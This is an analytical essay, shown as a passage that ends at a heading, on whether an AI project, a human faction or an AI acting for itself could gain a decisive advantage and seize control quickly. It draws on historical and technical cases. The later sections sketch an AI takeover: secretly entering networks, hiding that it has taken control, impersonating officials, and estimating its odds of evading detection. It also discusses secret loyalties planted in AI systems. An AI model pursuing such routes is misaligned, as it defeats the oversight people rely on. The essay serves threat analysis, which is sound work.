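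Renting chips from a cloud company might be the simplest way to hide a project. The data center and its owner would be publicly known, and the project would look like one customer among thousands. Epoch notes that US export controls generally allow Chinese customers to rent chips located outside China, subject to some restrictions. If a chip cost $2 an hour to rent, 10,000 of them for three months would cost about $43 million, which many companies and any large state could afford. The cloud company would know that a customer was using 10,000 chips, but it might not know who was behind the account or what they were training. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements, and only two would make cloud companies check who their customers are.

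### The Manhattan Project

The United States set up the Manhattan Project in August 1942 to build an atomic bomb, and about 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. The laboratory town of Los Alamos, which opened in 1943, did not appear on maps, and families arrived there under code names, as AI Frontiers recounts. Most workers did not know what they were making. Harry Truman learned the details only in April 1945, after becoming president. The public found out on 6 August, when the bomb destroyed Hiroshima.

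Soviet intelligence knew about Allied work on an atomic bomb years before the first test. Its agents in Britain reported on British plans for a bomb in autumn 1941, before the Manhattan Project existed. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, who reached Los Alamos in August 1944, gave his Soviet contact a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, a month before the test. Another physicist there, Theodore Hall, passed on information independently. American investigators identified Fuchs only in 1949, so for years the project's leaders didn't know how much the Soviets had learned.

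A frontier AI project today is also a huge industrial effort that depends on scarce specialists, many of them from abroad, and a rival has a strong reason to recruit one of them. Satellites and commercial records also make a large site much easier to find than it was in 1943.

The main difference from the Manhattan Project is that a spy could steal the finished product, the model weights. Klaus Fuchs's information saved the Soviets time, but they still had to build reactors and produce plutonium, and they didn't test a bomb until 29 August 1949. A state that stole an AI's weights and had enough chips could be using the AI within days.

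### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union kept a large weapons programme secret for much longer. It signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, and the next year it created Biopreparat, an organisation that officially developed vaccines and medicines. Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people, and its institutes secretly turned plague, smallpox and other diseases into weapons.

Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union had a secret biological weapons programme. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found the explanation plausible. The real scale of the programme became clear only after about 16 years, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's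 deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and told American officials much more.

Foreign analysts could see the buildings of Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons program, but couldn't tell what happened inside, because the equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. Rival states would have the same problem with an AI project, since the chips that train a model to help with tax returns can also train one to plan a coup.

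In other respects an AI project would be harder to hide than Biopreparat was. It would depend on chips from a few foreign factories and would have to double its equipment every few months to keep up. Biopreparat also worked in a closed society, where staff could rarely travel or talk to foreigners. A private company in California can't control its employees like that, though a state laboratory in an authoritarian country might be able to.

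### Knowing what the AI can do

Even a rival that has found a project may misjudge how far along it is. American intelligence knew that the Soviet Union was working on an atomic bomb, but on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet test, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first bomb. American aircraft had already collected radioactive dust from the explosion, and analysts soon used it to confirm the test, but a new AI system would leave no such evidence in the air.

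Computing power is only a rough guide to what a hidden project can do. If the project's software were 18 months ahead of everyone else's, and software efficiency doubled every 4.5 months, its computers would do 16 times as much as outsiders expected. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that even developers find many properties of their own models hard to verify. It describes computing power as more promising to monitor, but a rival that monitored it would learn only about the project's resources.

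This matters most in a software-driven takeoff like the one Chan and colleagues model. A company could go through much of it in a data centre that every major intelligence service has already photographed. The building would need no extra chips, electricity or cooling, so new satellite images would look the same. A rival would have to learn about the change from an employee, the company's network or something the AI did outside the data centre.

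## How large a lead would have to be

A project that stays hidden gains a lead over its rivals, but that lead is a decisive strategic advantage only if the project can use it to dominate everyone else. A four-month lead in AI normally wins a company some customers, but it could be worth much more while AI is speeding up its own development.

Bostrom's original argument compared the lead with the length of the takeoff. According to Hanson's review on Overcoming Bias, Bostrom thought the gaps between AI projects might resemble the years or decades between different countries' first nuclear weapons or rockets. A takeoff that lasted weeks would then end before the second project had begun. Bostrom concluded that a single project would probably take control unless the projects had joined forces beforehand.

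This reasoning doesn't apply to a 17-month takeoff with competitors a few months behind, because several projects would be taking off at once. More recent arguments rely on acceleration. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the name "dominance doctrine" for the view that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will overpower everyone else. Its proponents expect the project with the best AI to improve fastest once AI does the research, so even a small lead in capability would keep growing.

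### What four months could become

Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could turn a state's modest military lead into a decisive one, but they don't model a race. The figures below are arithmetic on their worked example, not results from their paper. Two developers with equal computing power follow the same path, and the follower starts four months after the leader:

| Months since the leader automated its research | Leader's software quality | Follower's software quality | Leader's advantage |
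|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.8 | 1 | 1.8 times |
| 10.5 | 8 | 3 | 2.7 times |
| 14 | 32 | 7 | 4.6 times |
| 16 | 128 | 14 | 9 times |
| 17.2 | 512 | 22 | 23 times |

The follower reaches every level exactly four months after the leader, but the gap in capability grows because the leader improves more in its latest four months than in the four before. If all the improvement went into running more copies, the leader's 20 million AI researchers would have become about 10 billion by the last row, while the follower would have about 440 million. A follower only one month behind would trail by a factor of a little over three.

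The gap widens only if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. If r were exactly 1, the follower would stay behind by a factor of about 1.8. If r were 0.72, as in the slow version of the example, the leader's software would be only about 7% better than the follower's after the leader's had doubled nine times. The claim that a small lead must grow is therefore as uncertain as the estimates of r.

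A factor of 23 is about four and a half doublings, which would take roughly 20 months at today's pace. So at its widest in this example, the four-month lead represents as much software progress as a 20-month lead would now. That is a large gap between two AI companies, but it isn't obviously enough for one of them to take over the world.

### Comparisons with past wars

Several writers have used history to judge how much a technical lead helps in a conflict. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) started from Christiano's remark that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. He asked how far ahead a country would have had to be during the Industrial Revolution to conquer everyone else.

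He thought the lead would have to be about 30 years. He borrowed the Elo system from chess, in which a player rated 400 points higher wins about 90% of the time. By his estimate, Germany in 1939 would have had about a 400-point advantage over the entire world of 1910. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If everything happened 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough. Even in a gradual takeoff, he thought there was at least a 30% chance that one project would get far enough ahead to take over.

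In Kokotajlo's sketch of how this might happen, the leading project starts a year ahead, and leaks and spying reduce its lead to six months. He equates those six months with 15 to 150 years in the industrial era, but his own multipliers give 5 to 50. By his standard, fifty years would be more than enough and five would be far too little, so whether the lead is large enough depends on how fast progress becomes.

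Leopold Aschenbrenner uses a more recent war, the 1991 Gulf War, in *The free world must prevail*, a June 2024 essay from Situational Awareness. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, yet an American-led coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the victory to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could have the same effect, and that a few months might be enough in a rapid intelligence explosion.

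Both comparisons involve weapons that already existed. The coalition had spent decades developing and producing its equipment and months moving it to the Gulf. A company whose AI had just designed a better tank would still have to build it. The 1991 war also left Saddam Hussein in power. American forces removed him in 2003 and then spent years fighting an insurgency, so even an overwhelming military lead over one country did not give them secure control of it.

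### Hoarding, leaks and theft

Kokotajlo used a simple model to answer Hanson's objection that a lone project would have to out-innovate the whole world. In the model, each project makes discoveries at its own rate, decides whether to publish them, and can use its own secrets and everything others have published.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leading project makes 10 discoveries a month and nine competitors make 9 each. The leader keeps its discoveries secret and the others publish all of theirs. After a year, each competitor can use 972 discoveries, while the leader can use those plus 120 of its own. The leader is ahead of every competitor, although it made only 11% of the world's discoveries. The model answers Hanson's objection as he stated it, but it assumes that competitors keep publishing while the leader doesn't. If the competitors shared their discoveries only with one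 another, they could each use 972, while the leader would have only its own 120.

Kokotajlo thought such an alliance would be hard to form, because AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. He also noted that a successful alliance might itself gain a decisive advantage, though control would then at least be in more hands.

Secrets also leak, and if half of the leader's 120 discoveries got out, its advantage would halve. Britain tried to keep its early industrial machinery from spreading abroad and failed, because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and skills. Kokotajlo expected an AI project to keep its secrets better than a whole economy could. Even if research became 10 to 100 times faster, he doubted that leaks would become that much more frequent, since people and institutions would still work at their old speed. The leader could then make a great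 deal of progress in the few months it ordinarily takes for a secret to get out.

Stealing the model itself would close the gap much faster. Suppose the follower in the example above steals the leader's weights and research code and starts using them two weeks later. At the leader's ninth doubling, the follower would trail by a factor of about 2 instead of 23. The gap would start growing again the next day, so the thief would have to keep stealing or improve the copy as quickly as the victim did. But Aschenbrenner warns that a thief who took fewer precautions might get through the rest of the intelligence explosion faster and overtake the victim.

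Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, cite a five-level security scale on which only the highest level can stop the most determined efforts of a well-resourced state. They report that experts generally put AI companies at level 2 or 3, and they doubt that a few months of work could raise this to 4 or 5. If they are right, a company would find it hard to keep a long lead over a capable state even if nobody inside the company talked, because the state could steal its work.

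Publication and sales also help followers. A published method saves them the research, but they still have to train a model with it. When a company sells access to a model, competitors can train their own systems on its answers, which is called distillation. The company can prevent this by keeping the model to itself, but then it earns no income from the model. Hanson thought the lost income would hold an isolated project back. Kokotajlo replied in 2019 that investors, parent companies or governments could fund such a project for around five years, as Google's parent company was then doing with DeepMind.

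### How far ahead the leaders are

Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, were four months behind the best closed ones, according to the title of a page that Chan and colleagues cite. That is the same lag as in the example above. So on Epoch's measure, no developer of a publicly available model was much more than four months ahead of the rest of the world.

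China's lag is probably similar for released models, since many of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies. In June 2024 Aschenbrenner wrote that Chinese models were at best comparable to those of America's second-tier developers. He expected American companies to develop better algorithms that would help as much as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, and then expected spies to steal them.

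The gap between the leading American companies is harder to state as one number, because they overtake each other and are good at different things. In an early pitch deck quoted by Amadori and colleagues, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". That doesn't seem to have happened yet, since Anthropic estimated in June 2026 that many of its competitors would need only 6 to 12 months to match Mythos.

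All these comparisons leave out models that a company keeps for itself, so a leader that keeps its models secret is further ahead than it appears. If the leader has been using an unreleased model for three months while its rivals release theirs immediately, an apparent lead of four months is actually seven. In the worked example, a follower seven months behind would trail by a factor of about 70 at the leader's ninth doubling.

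A lead that would disappear within a year under present conditions could become permanent if the economics changed. RAND modelled two competing economies to find out when economic feedback turns a temporary lead in advanced AI into a lasting one. It warns that governments could overreact to a lead that would soon disappear, or fail to notice conditions that would make a lead last.

### Rivals who are only slightly behind

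An AI that could defeat every army of 2026 might not defeat a rival whose own AI was a few months behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this with numbered levels of capability. If progress is fairly continuous, a lead of one level may never be enough to dominate a rival, and a project at level 30 might need its rivals to be no higher than level 15. People who favour racing seem to imagine some level at which AI dominates everything below it, including the level just before.

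In the worked example, the leader's software at its ninth doubling is 512 times better than that of a country that never automated its research, but only 23 times better than the follower's. Whether a 23-fold lead is enough depends on the contest, because a small lead is more dangerous when attacking is much easier than defending. In computer security, Chan and colleagues note, attack and defence might keep pace with each other because both are digital, though defenders' organisations may be slower. A new biological virus could spread by itself, while people would have to manufacture and distribute the vaccine.

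Most military power also depends on manufacturing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that countries are unlikely to turn AI advances into military dominance quickly. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having many of the most important weapons, such as drones, and robotics is advancing too slowly to produce them rapidly.

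Aschenbrenner expects that robots will eventually build more robot factories, so that the leading economy grows by tens of percent a year. But a short lead would give only a small advantage. If two equal economies each grew by 30% a year and one started four months earlier, it would be about 9% larger. Even if they doubled every year, it would be only 26% larger. A rival might also start with more industry. Aschenbrenner notes that over the previous decade China had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States already had in total.

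Nuclear weapons are another obstacle, since a state that can destroy its attacker's cities is hard to dominate. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could overcome this. Better sensors might find submarines and mobile missile launchers, millions of tiny drones might disable the weapons, and mass-produced interceptors might stop whatever was launched. He mentions that defenders intercepted 99% of the 300 missiles in Iran's attack on Israel.

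But even 99% may not be enough against nuclear weapons, because three of those 300 missiles got through. An attacker would also have to find nearly every weapon before striking. If a rival had ten submarines at sea and the attacker had an independent 95% chance of finding each one, it would find all ten only about 60% of the time. Even at 99% each, it would have about a one-in-ten chance of missing at least one and risking nuclear retaliation. An AI indifferent to human deaths might accept that risk more readily than a government would.

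*Superintelligence and the triple risk of an AI race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports the political scientist James Fearon's argument that states could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to defeat. It also reports a more pessimistic view, that people judging whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. Nobody can rule that out. But a leader that had to invent new weapons, build them and hide them from a well-armed rival would probably need a lead of years, unless it could disable the rival's forces through software alone.

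### The American nuclear monopoly

From July 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. This period is the best historical test of whether a technical lead gives a country control over others.

The American lead in atomic weapons did not give the United States control over the Soviet Union. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected an American plan to put atomic energy under an international authority. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin. The United States flew in food and coal for almost a year. It also sent bombers to Britain as a warning, but they weren't equipped to carry atomic bombs.

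Part of the reason was that the United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later, and few aircraft that could deliver them. The Soviet army could have advanced into Western Europe while American bombers were still attacking Soviet cities. American leaders also had to consider their allies and voters, who had just been through a world war. Most of those leaders did not want to conquer the world, so the monopoly is a weak test of what a more ruthless government could have done.

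An AI lead might be more useful than the American lead in nuclear weapons was. Unlike a bomb, an AI could help design its successor, so the lead might grow by itself, and it could help its owner find the enemy's bombers. A company could copy a new AI system onto all of its computers within hours, while workers had to make each bomb from scarce plutonium or uranium. AI could also help with persuasion, spying and sabotage, which a government could use without destroying a city or admitting that it had done anything.

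In other ways, the bomb gave the United States a better position than a lead in AI would give a country now. Soviet spies could steal the bomb's design, but the Soviet Union still had to make its own plutonium. A thief who copies an AI's weights has the finished product. No other country had nuclear weapons in 1945, whereas a country that pulled ahead in AI now would face several nuclear powers from the start.

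### Who the one group would be

If a country or company gained a decisive advantage, its members would not necessarily all share it. A company would have to prevail over its own government before it could rule anyone else. The government has police and soldiers near the company's data centres, and it can cut off their electricity. A faction inside the company would first have to get past its colleagues, who can see the computer logs and may control the passwords.

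These domestic opponents might be easier to surprise than a foreign rival with its own advanced AI. Suppose a company's internal model is six months ahead of any its government uses, but only one month ahead of a foreign competitor's. The company's lead may be far too small to matter against the competitor, but it could be large against the officials who are supposed to oversee the company. Chan and colleagues mention that people with secret access to the best systems might use them to persuade key decision-makers. A faction within the company could have an even larger lead over its colleagues if it had a model that no one else there knew about.

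Coup plotters have usually needed the cooperation of many people who could refuse. In August 1991, the heads of the Soviet security service, army and police tried to seize power in Moscow. They had formal command of nearly all the armed force in the country, but an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, where the plotters' opponents had gathered, and the coup collapsed within three days.

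Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI could remove this protection by replacing the people whose cooperation a coup requires. They describe three ways this could happen. A head of government or chief executive could openly build an AI workforce that obeys them personally. Someone could hide a secret loyalty in systems that other institutions, including the army, then adopt. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

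The first two routes require almost no lead over other countries. If an army replaced its soldiers with robots that obeyed one person, that person could take over the country even with AI that was a year out of date. Aschenbrenner writes that a perfectly obedient robotic police and army would end a dictator's risk of coups and popular rebellions. Chan and colleagues, citing the coup paper, warn that in the longer run, automating important functions of the state could reduce the human support needed to seize power. Armies and police forces still consist mostly of people, so plotters would need many of them to obey in order to hold a capital.

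A faction that took over one country would not control the others. In the United States, it would gain the army, the nuclear weapons and the computers of every AI company on US territory, which could increase its lead considerably. But China would still have its own AI developers and nuclear missiles. Amadori and colleagues add that a state that won an AI race might not stay stable internally, so the group that began the race might not be in control at the end.

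The one group could also be the AI itself, which is the case that worries Kokotajlo most. He doesn't expect people to take over the world, and he thinks a human project that kept control of its AI might instead help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AI projects. An AI acting against its makers would first have to get past the company, like any other faction. But it wouldn't need to recruit colleagues if copies of itself already did most of the company's work and cooperated with one another.

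## What seizing control within minutes would require

Suppose that a company, a faction or an AI acting for itself already has a system capable enough to take over the world. Its execution time, from the first open move until others can no longer reverse the result, depends on what it still has to do. Any takeover would have at least four parts, which could overlap. The times below are rough guesses based on past events:

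| Part of a takeover | Shortest plausible time | What could make it longer |
|---|---|---|
| Getting access to systems | Minutes, if they share a weakness or the attacker is already inside | Separate networks, and approvals that need a person |
| Disabling opposition | Minutes for computers, about half an hour for missiles between continents | Forces that can act without their networks |
| Holding territory and production | About a day in one country, if soldiers and workers obey | Resistance, or having to build robots first |
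| Keeping control | No fixed end | Opponents who recover and adapt |

The guess of a day is based on how quickly some coups have succeeded. On 25 April 1974, Portuguese officers began moving their troops soon after midnight, and the prime minister surrendered that evening. But the officers already commanded those soldiers, crowds welcomed them, and they were taking over only one country.

### Three events at digital speed

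On 25 January 2003, a computer worm called Slammer, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, spread around the world. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, estimated that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. Within ten minutes, the worm had reached more than 90% of the machines it could infect.

With an earlier worm, Code Red, the number of infected machines doubled about every 37 minutes, because the worm had to wait for replies from the machines it contacted. Slammer could send copies of itself without waiting. Going from one infected machine to 75,000 takes about 16 doublings, which is roughly ten hours at Code Red's pace and a little over two minutes at Slammer's. Slammer actually took longer, partly because its own traffic clogged the networks.

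People at many sites began blocking the worm within an hour, but by then it had infected nearly every vulnerable machine. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against such worms have to be automatic. They also warned that a worm could stop spreading after ten minutes and lie dormant. Investigators might then need hours or days to identify the attack, and might never find some of the infected machines.

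The Slammer worm infected at least 75,000 machines, none of which had installed a fix that Microsoft had released about six months earlier. Airlines cancelled flights and cash machines failed. But the worm contained no instructions except to spread, so its maker couldn't use it to run an airline or a bank.

The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010 began when a large fund started selling 75,000 futures contracts at 2:32 p.m. in New York. The contracts, which rise and fall with the American stock market, were worth about $4.1 billion. According to the regulators' explanation, quoted in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (Marron, 2010), the fund's program sold contracts at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought many of them and quickly resold them. In three minutes these firms traded nearly 140,000 contracts while reducing their own holdings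 by only about 2,000. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster. It finished in 20 minutes, whereas the fund had once needed more than five hours to sell the same number.

The official report, CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), describes share indices falling by a further 5–6% within minutes and recovering almost as quickly. The journalist Drum (2010) recounts that prices apparently stabilised after a five-second pause in trading at 2:45:28 p.m. The pause came in time because the exchange had automated it beforehand. One fund had set off a market-wide fall within minutes, but it hadn't meant to and couldn't control where prices went.

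At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed its customers' Windows computers. It corrected the update 78 minutes later, according to its *Technical Details on Today's Outage* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected about 8.5 million devices. This was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of the affected machines ran critical services. Repairs took much longer. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that about 99% of the company's Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days later.

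The update reached so many computers because their owners had given CrowdStrike's software deep access long before. This is probably the most useful of the three cases for thinking about a takeover, since it shows how quickly somebody with existing access could affect millions of machines. But the update only crashed the computers, and an attacker can't control a crashed computer.

### Why disruption is faster than control

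An attacker can stop a power station by making one essential part fail, but running it requires every essential part to work, as well as fuel, repairs and a grid that can take the electricity. Similarly, an attacker can often disable a port, army or government with a single success, but has to get many things right every day to use it.

Control also has to last. Suppose an attacker has seized a country, and each day its opponents have a 1% chance of winning back something the attacker needs to stay in control. The attacker would have a 74% chance of lasting a month, but less than a 3% chance of lasting a year. It could improve those odds by disarming its opponents or replacing the people it depended on, but both would take time.

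Disruption can also hurt the AI itself, which runs in data centres that need electricity, cooling and spare parts. If it shut down the power grid, its data centres would depend on backup generators, which often have only a day or two of fuel. If it damaged the grid's large transformers, new ones could take two years or more to arrive. An AI that wanted to keep running would have to spare the power stations and their workers until it could replace the workers.

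Some attackers would only need to cause disruption. An AI that wanted to destroy civilisation and didn't care about its own survival wouldn't have to run anything afterwards. A state might need to disable its rival's communications for only an hour while its own forces took control.

An attacker might also gain control by threatening further disruption. If governments gave in, their officials and workers would keep the country running for the attacker, who wouldn't need robots. This seems to be the quickest way to control a large economy that still depends on people. But it would probably take hours or days, because people need time to hear a threat, believe it and decide to give in. Some governments might refuse.

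### Missiles, disease and factories

Missiles are among the fastest ways to destroy something on another continent. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine might take 10 to 15. Missiles can destroy a capital but not occupy it, and a nuclear power could retaliate within the same half-hour.

Disease spreads much more slowly. Infections with the Omicron coronavirus variant doubled every two to three days in some places. Even if infections doubled every two days, they would take about six and a half weeks to grow from a thousand to eight billion, and real epidemics slow down as they run out of people to infect. A very deadly disease would also kill workers an attacker might still need.

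Building things takes longer still. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory unusually fast, but it still took almost a year from the start of construction to the first deliveries in December 2019. An advanced chip factory usually takes several years. Companies install around half a million industrial robots a year, while more than three billion people have jobs. If robot production doubled every year, it would take about 11 years to make a billion robots.

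A superintelligence could presumably build faster than people do, but *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* points out that the AI couldn't use better construction or transport methods until somebody had built the machines they require. It would have to start with the factories, roads and power lines that exist now, and it would need permits and contracts until it was strong enough to ignore governments.

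In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) describe a similar gap between digital and physical work in defence. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine, the next American type to carry nuclear missiles, began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. Even modest changes to nuclear warheads typically take a decade. By contrast, Generous and colleagues estimate that AI could generate and test a thousand new algorithms for factoring large numbers in a few minutes, for a few hundred dollars. Nearly all of the algorithms would fail, but many codes rely on this factoring being hard, so one success could give access to many systems at once.

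### Molecular machines

The physical limits might disappear if an AI could build things without ordinary factories. The engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that people could one day make molecule-sized machines that would assemble other molecules exactly to a design. Some of these machines could also copy themselves, so production could start from almost nothing and grow the way bacteria do.

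Yudkowsky described how an AI without a body might gain physical power. In his scenario, which a reader quotes in a comment on *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, the AI works out how proteins fold and emails a laboratory to order some. The proteins assemble themselves into a simple machine, which builds a better one, and a few days later the AI has advanced molecular technology. Even this scenario takes days rather than minutes, partly because the proteins have to be delivered.

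The same reader thought the machines could ideally double every 100 seconds and produce a million intercontinental missiles in about two hours. Two hours is 72 doublings, enough to turn a few trillionths of a gram into tens of thousands of tonnes. But machines multiplying this fast would soon run out of energy and materials. The descendants of a single bacterium, doubling every 20 minutes, would outweigh the Earth in under two days if they never ran out of food. The reader suggested taking uranium for the warheads from the sea, and a second reader replied that this would use more water than the Mediterranean holds. The second reader's figures give about half the Mediterranean, which is still an enormous amount to filter in two hours.

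The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley made the best-known objection from chemistry in 2001. He argued that a molecular machine would need "fingers" to move single atoms. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too thick, and the atoms they picked up would stick to them. When he and Drexler debated this in print in 2003, Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers, and that living cells already contain molecular machines that build proteins precisely. Smalley replied that these machines work in water and can make only certain materials, which don't include steel or silicon chips.

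Cells are proof that self-copying molecular machinery is possible, but not that anyone could make it double in 100 seconds, survive outdoors and build missiles. In 2006, a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast or how accurate manufacturing of this kind might become.

The need for experiments is a further obstacle. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* argues that new technology needs physical tests and prototypes, and that computers can't simulate most physical systems well enough to replace them. AI has since weakened this argument a little. Google DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold predicts the structures of many proteins almost as accurately as experiments can measure them. Generous and colleagues calculate that getting this far would have taken until the 2070s at the earlier rate of progress.

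AI has therefore done much of the first step in Yudkowsky's scenario, but molecular factories haven't followed. Knowing a protein's shape is only one of many problems in building them. AlphaFold also learned from more than 100,000 structures measured in laboratories, and no similar data exist for machines that nobody has built. A superintelligence might manage with far less data, but it would probably still need some experiments, and each would take time.

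### How much intelligence speeds up discovery

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) uses a simulation to study how much faster a more intelligent researcher makes discoveries. A simulated agent repeatedly chooses an idea and tests it. Some ideas fail, and the agent can test some only after earlier ones have succeeded. Every test takes the same time regardless of the agent's intelligence, except that tests needing official approval take longer.

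The agent's intelligence is a number between 0 and 1, here called q. With probability q the agent picks the best idea available, and otherwise it picks at random. If a share p of the ideas would work, its chance of picking one of them is:

q + (1 − q) × p

Luuk gives an ordinary agent a q of 0.1 and a superintelligent one a q of 0.9. If half the ideas work, the ordinary agent picks a good one 55% of the time and the superintelligent agent 95% of the time, so the superintelligent agent is about 1.7 times as fast. If hardly any ideas work, the chances are close to 10% and 90%, and the superintelligent agent is almost nine times as fast. It can never be more than nine times as fast, because 0.9 is nine times 0.1.

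The simulation gave these average times, in units where a digital test takes 1 and a physical test takes 100:

| Task | Ordinary agent | Superintelligent agent | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, with most of the knowledge available at the start | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 times |
| Digital research | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 times |
| Digital research with slow approvals | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 times |
| Physical research | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 times |
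| Physical research with slow approvals | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 times |

The speed-up of only 1.8 applies to the easy task, where even random choices soon succeed. In physical research, intelligence helped almost as much as the model allows, but the agent still had to wait for its tests. If each test took a day, the ordinary agent would finish in about three months and the superintelligent agent in about ten days, which is fast but still far longer than minutes.

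Approvals slowed the superintelligent agent far more than the ordinary one. In the digital task, the superintelligent agent took almost five times as long with approvals, while the ordinary agent took only 1.6 times as long because it was already spending most of its time on ideas that failed.

The limit of nine follows from the values Luuk chose for the two agents, so it doesn't measure what a real superintelligence could do. The simulated agents test only one idea at a time, but a real superintelligence might design an experiment that tests hundreds at once, or find a quick substitute for a slow one. Luuk acknowledges that the model also leaves out new instruments that could shorten later tests. Still, if a plan depends on a series of physical tests, each of which needs the result of the last, it will take at least as long as those tests, however much the AI thinks.

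Luuk treats purely digital work as an exception to his argument because computers can test it very quickly. A takeover in minutes would therefore have to rely on software and machines that already exist.

### What AI can do in cyberattacks

States have had cyber weapons for decades, but these have rarely had broad or lasting effects. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026), a paper for RAND, describes three difficulties that help explain why: attackers can't confidently predict an operation's effects, they have to work around complicated secrecy rules, and they have too few experts to carry out sophisticated attacks on a large scale.

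He expects AI to help mainly with the shortage of experts. If one AI system can do an expert's work, a company can run thousands of copies against thousands of targets. An AI acting for itself also wouldn't have to follow a government's secrecy rules. But it might still struggle to predict an attack's effects, because it couldn't rehearse on another country's real power grid or army. A failed attack on one target would usually do little harm to the state that launched it, but a failed attack during an attempt to take over the world could warn everybody else while they were still able to respond.

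Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) compared AI agents with people in offensive cyber operations in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, also for RAND. They say that the simpler tests are now too easy for AI, and that realistic ones need people actively defending the network. Such tests cost much more, and the results depend on the defenders' skill. Without these tests, it's hard to know whether an AI that breaks into a practice network would also beat staff who notice the attack and start disconnecting machines.

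RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* reports a randomised trial of how much AI helps attackers who are not experts. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, commissioned the trial, which had 157 participants and ran from September 2025 to January 2026. How much AI helps non-experts matters a great deal for crime but less for a takeover, where the AI itself would be the expert. The trial also ended before Anthropic gave its partners Claude Mythos Preview.

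AI has also broken into real systems, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in July 2026. A more capable AI could probably get into many systems quickly, especially those with old or shared weaknesses. There is much less evidence that it could disable a whole army by attacking the army's computers. None of these tests measured whether an AI could keep control of what it had attacked.

### Long preparation and a short final step

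A takeover within minutes is most plausible if nearly all of the work happens beforehand and in secret. An AI might spend months getting into networks and gaining people's trust. It might also arrange for armies and factories to run on software that secretly obeys it, one of the routes to a coup that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe. Its first open move would then only have to change who gives the orders. CrowdStrike's update similarly spread within minutes through access the company had spent years building.

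Luuk describes a related case in which a system able to cause a catastrophe already exists and the AI lacks only the authority to use it. The AI then doesn't need to invent anything, so his argument about slow experiments doesn't apply. An army of robots would be such a system, and it could change sides almost as fast as an order could reach it.

No large country is close to having a robot army, so an AI that suddenly announced it was in charge would depend on millions of people who could ignore it, ask questions or switch something off. It might do better by hiding that it had taken control. If it could imitate ministers and generals well enough, people might follow its orders for hours or days without knowing who had sent them. But stranger orders would attract more suspicion, especially orders to attack the capital or arrest the government.

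More preparation makes the final step shorter and safer for the attacker, but it also leaves more time for something to go wrong, such as somebody noticing. Suppose preparation takes 300 days, and each day there is a 0.5% chance that somebody finds out and understands what is happening. The AI would have about a 22% chance of staying hidden until the end. If the daily chance were 0.1%, it would have about a 74% chance. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how much depends on how well the AI hides.

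To take over the world, the AI would have to make these preparations in every country that could resist it. Some of those countries keep important weapons off ordinary networks, and a few may have advanced AI of their own searching for intruders. If six countries could resist and the AI had an independent 80% chance of completing its preparations unnoticed in each, it would have only about a 26% chance of succeeding in all six. Otherwise, at least one country would discover the plan early or still be able to fight back after the final step.

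## How others would try to stop it

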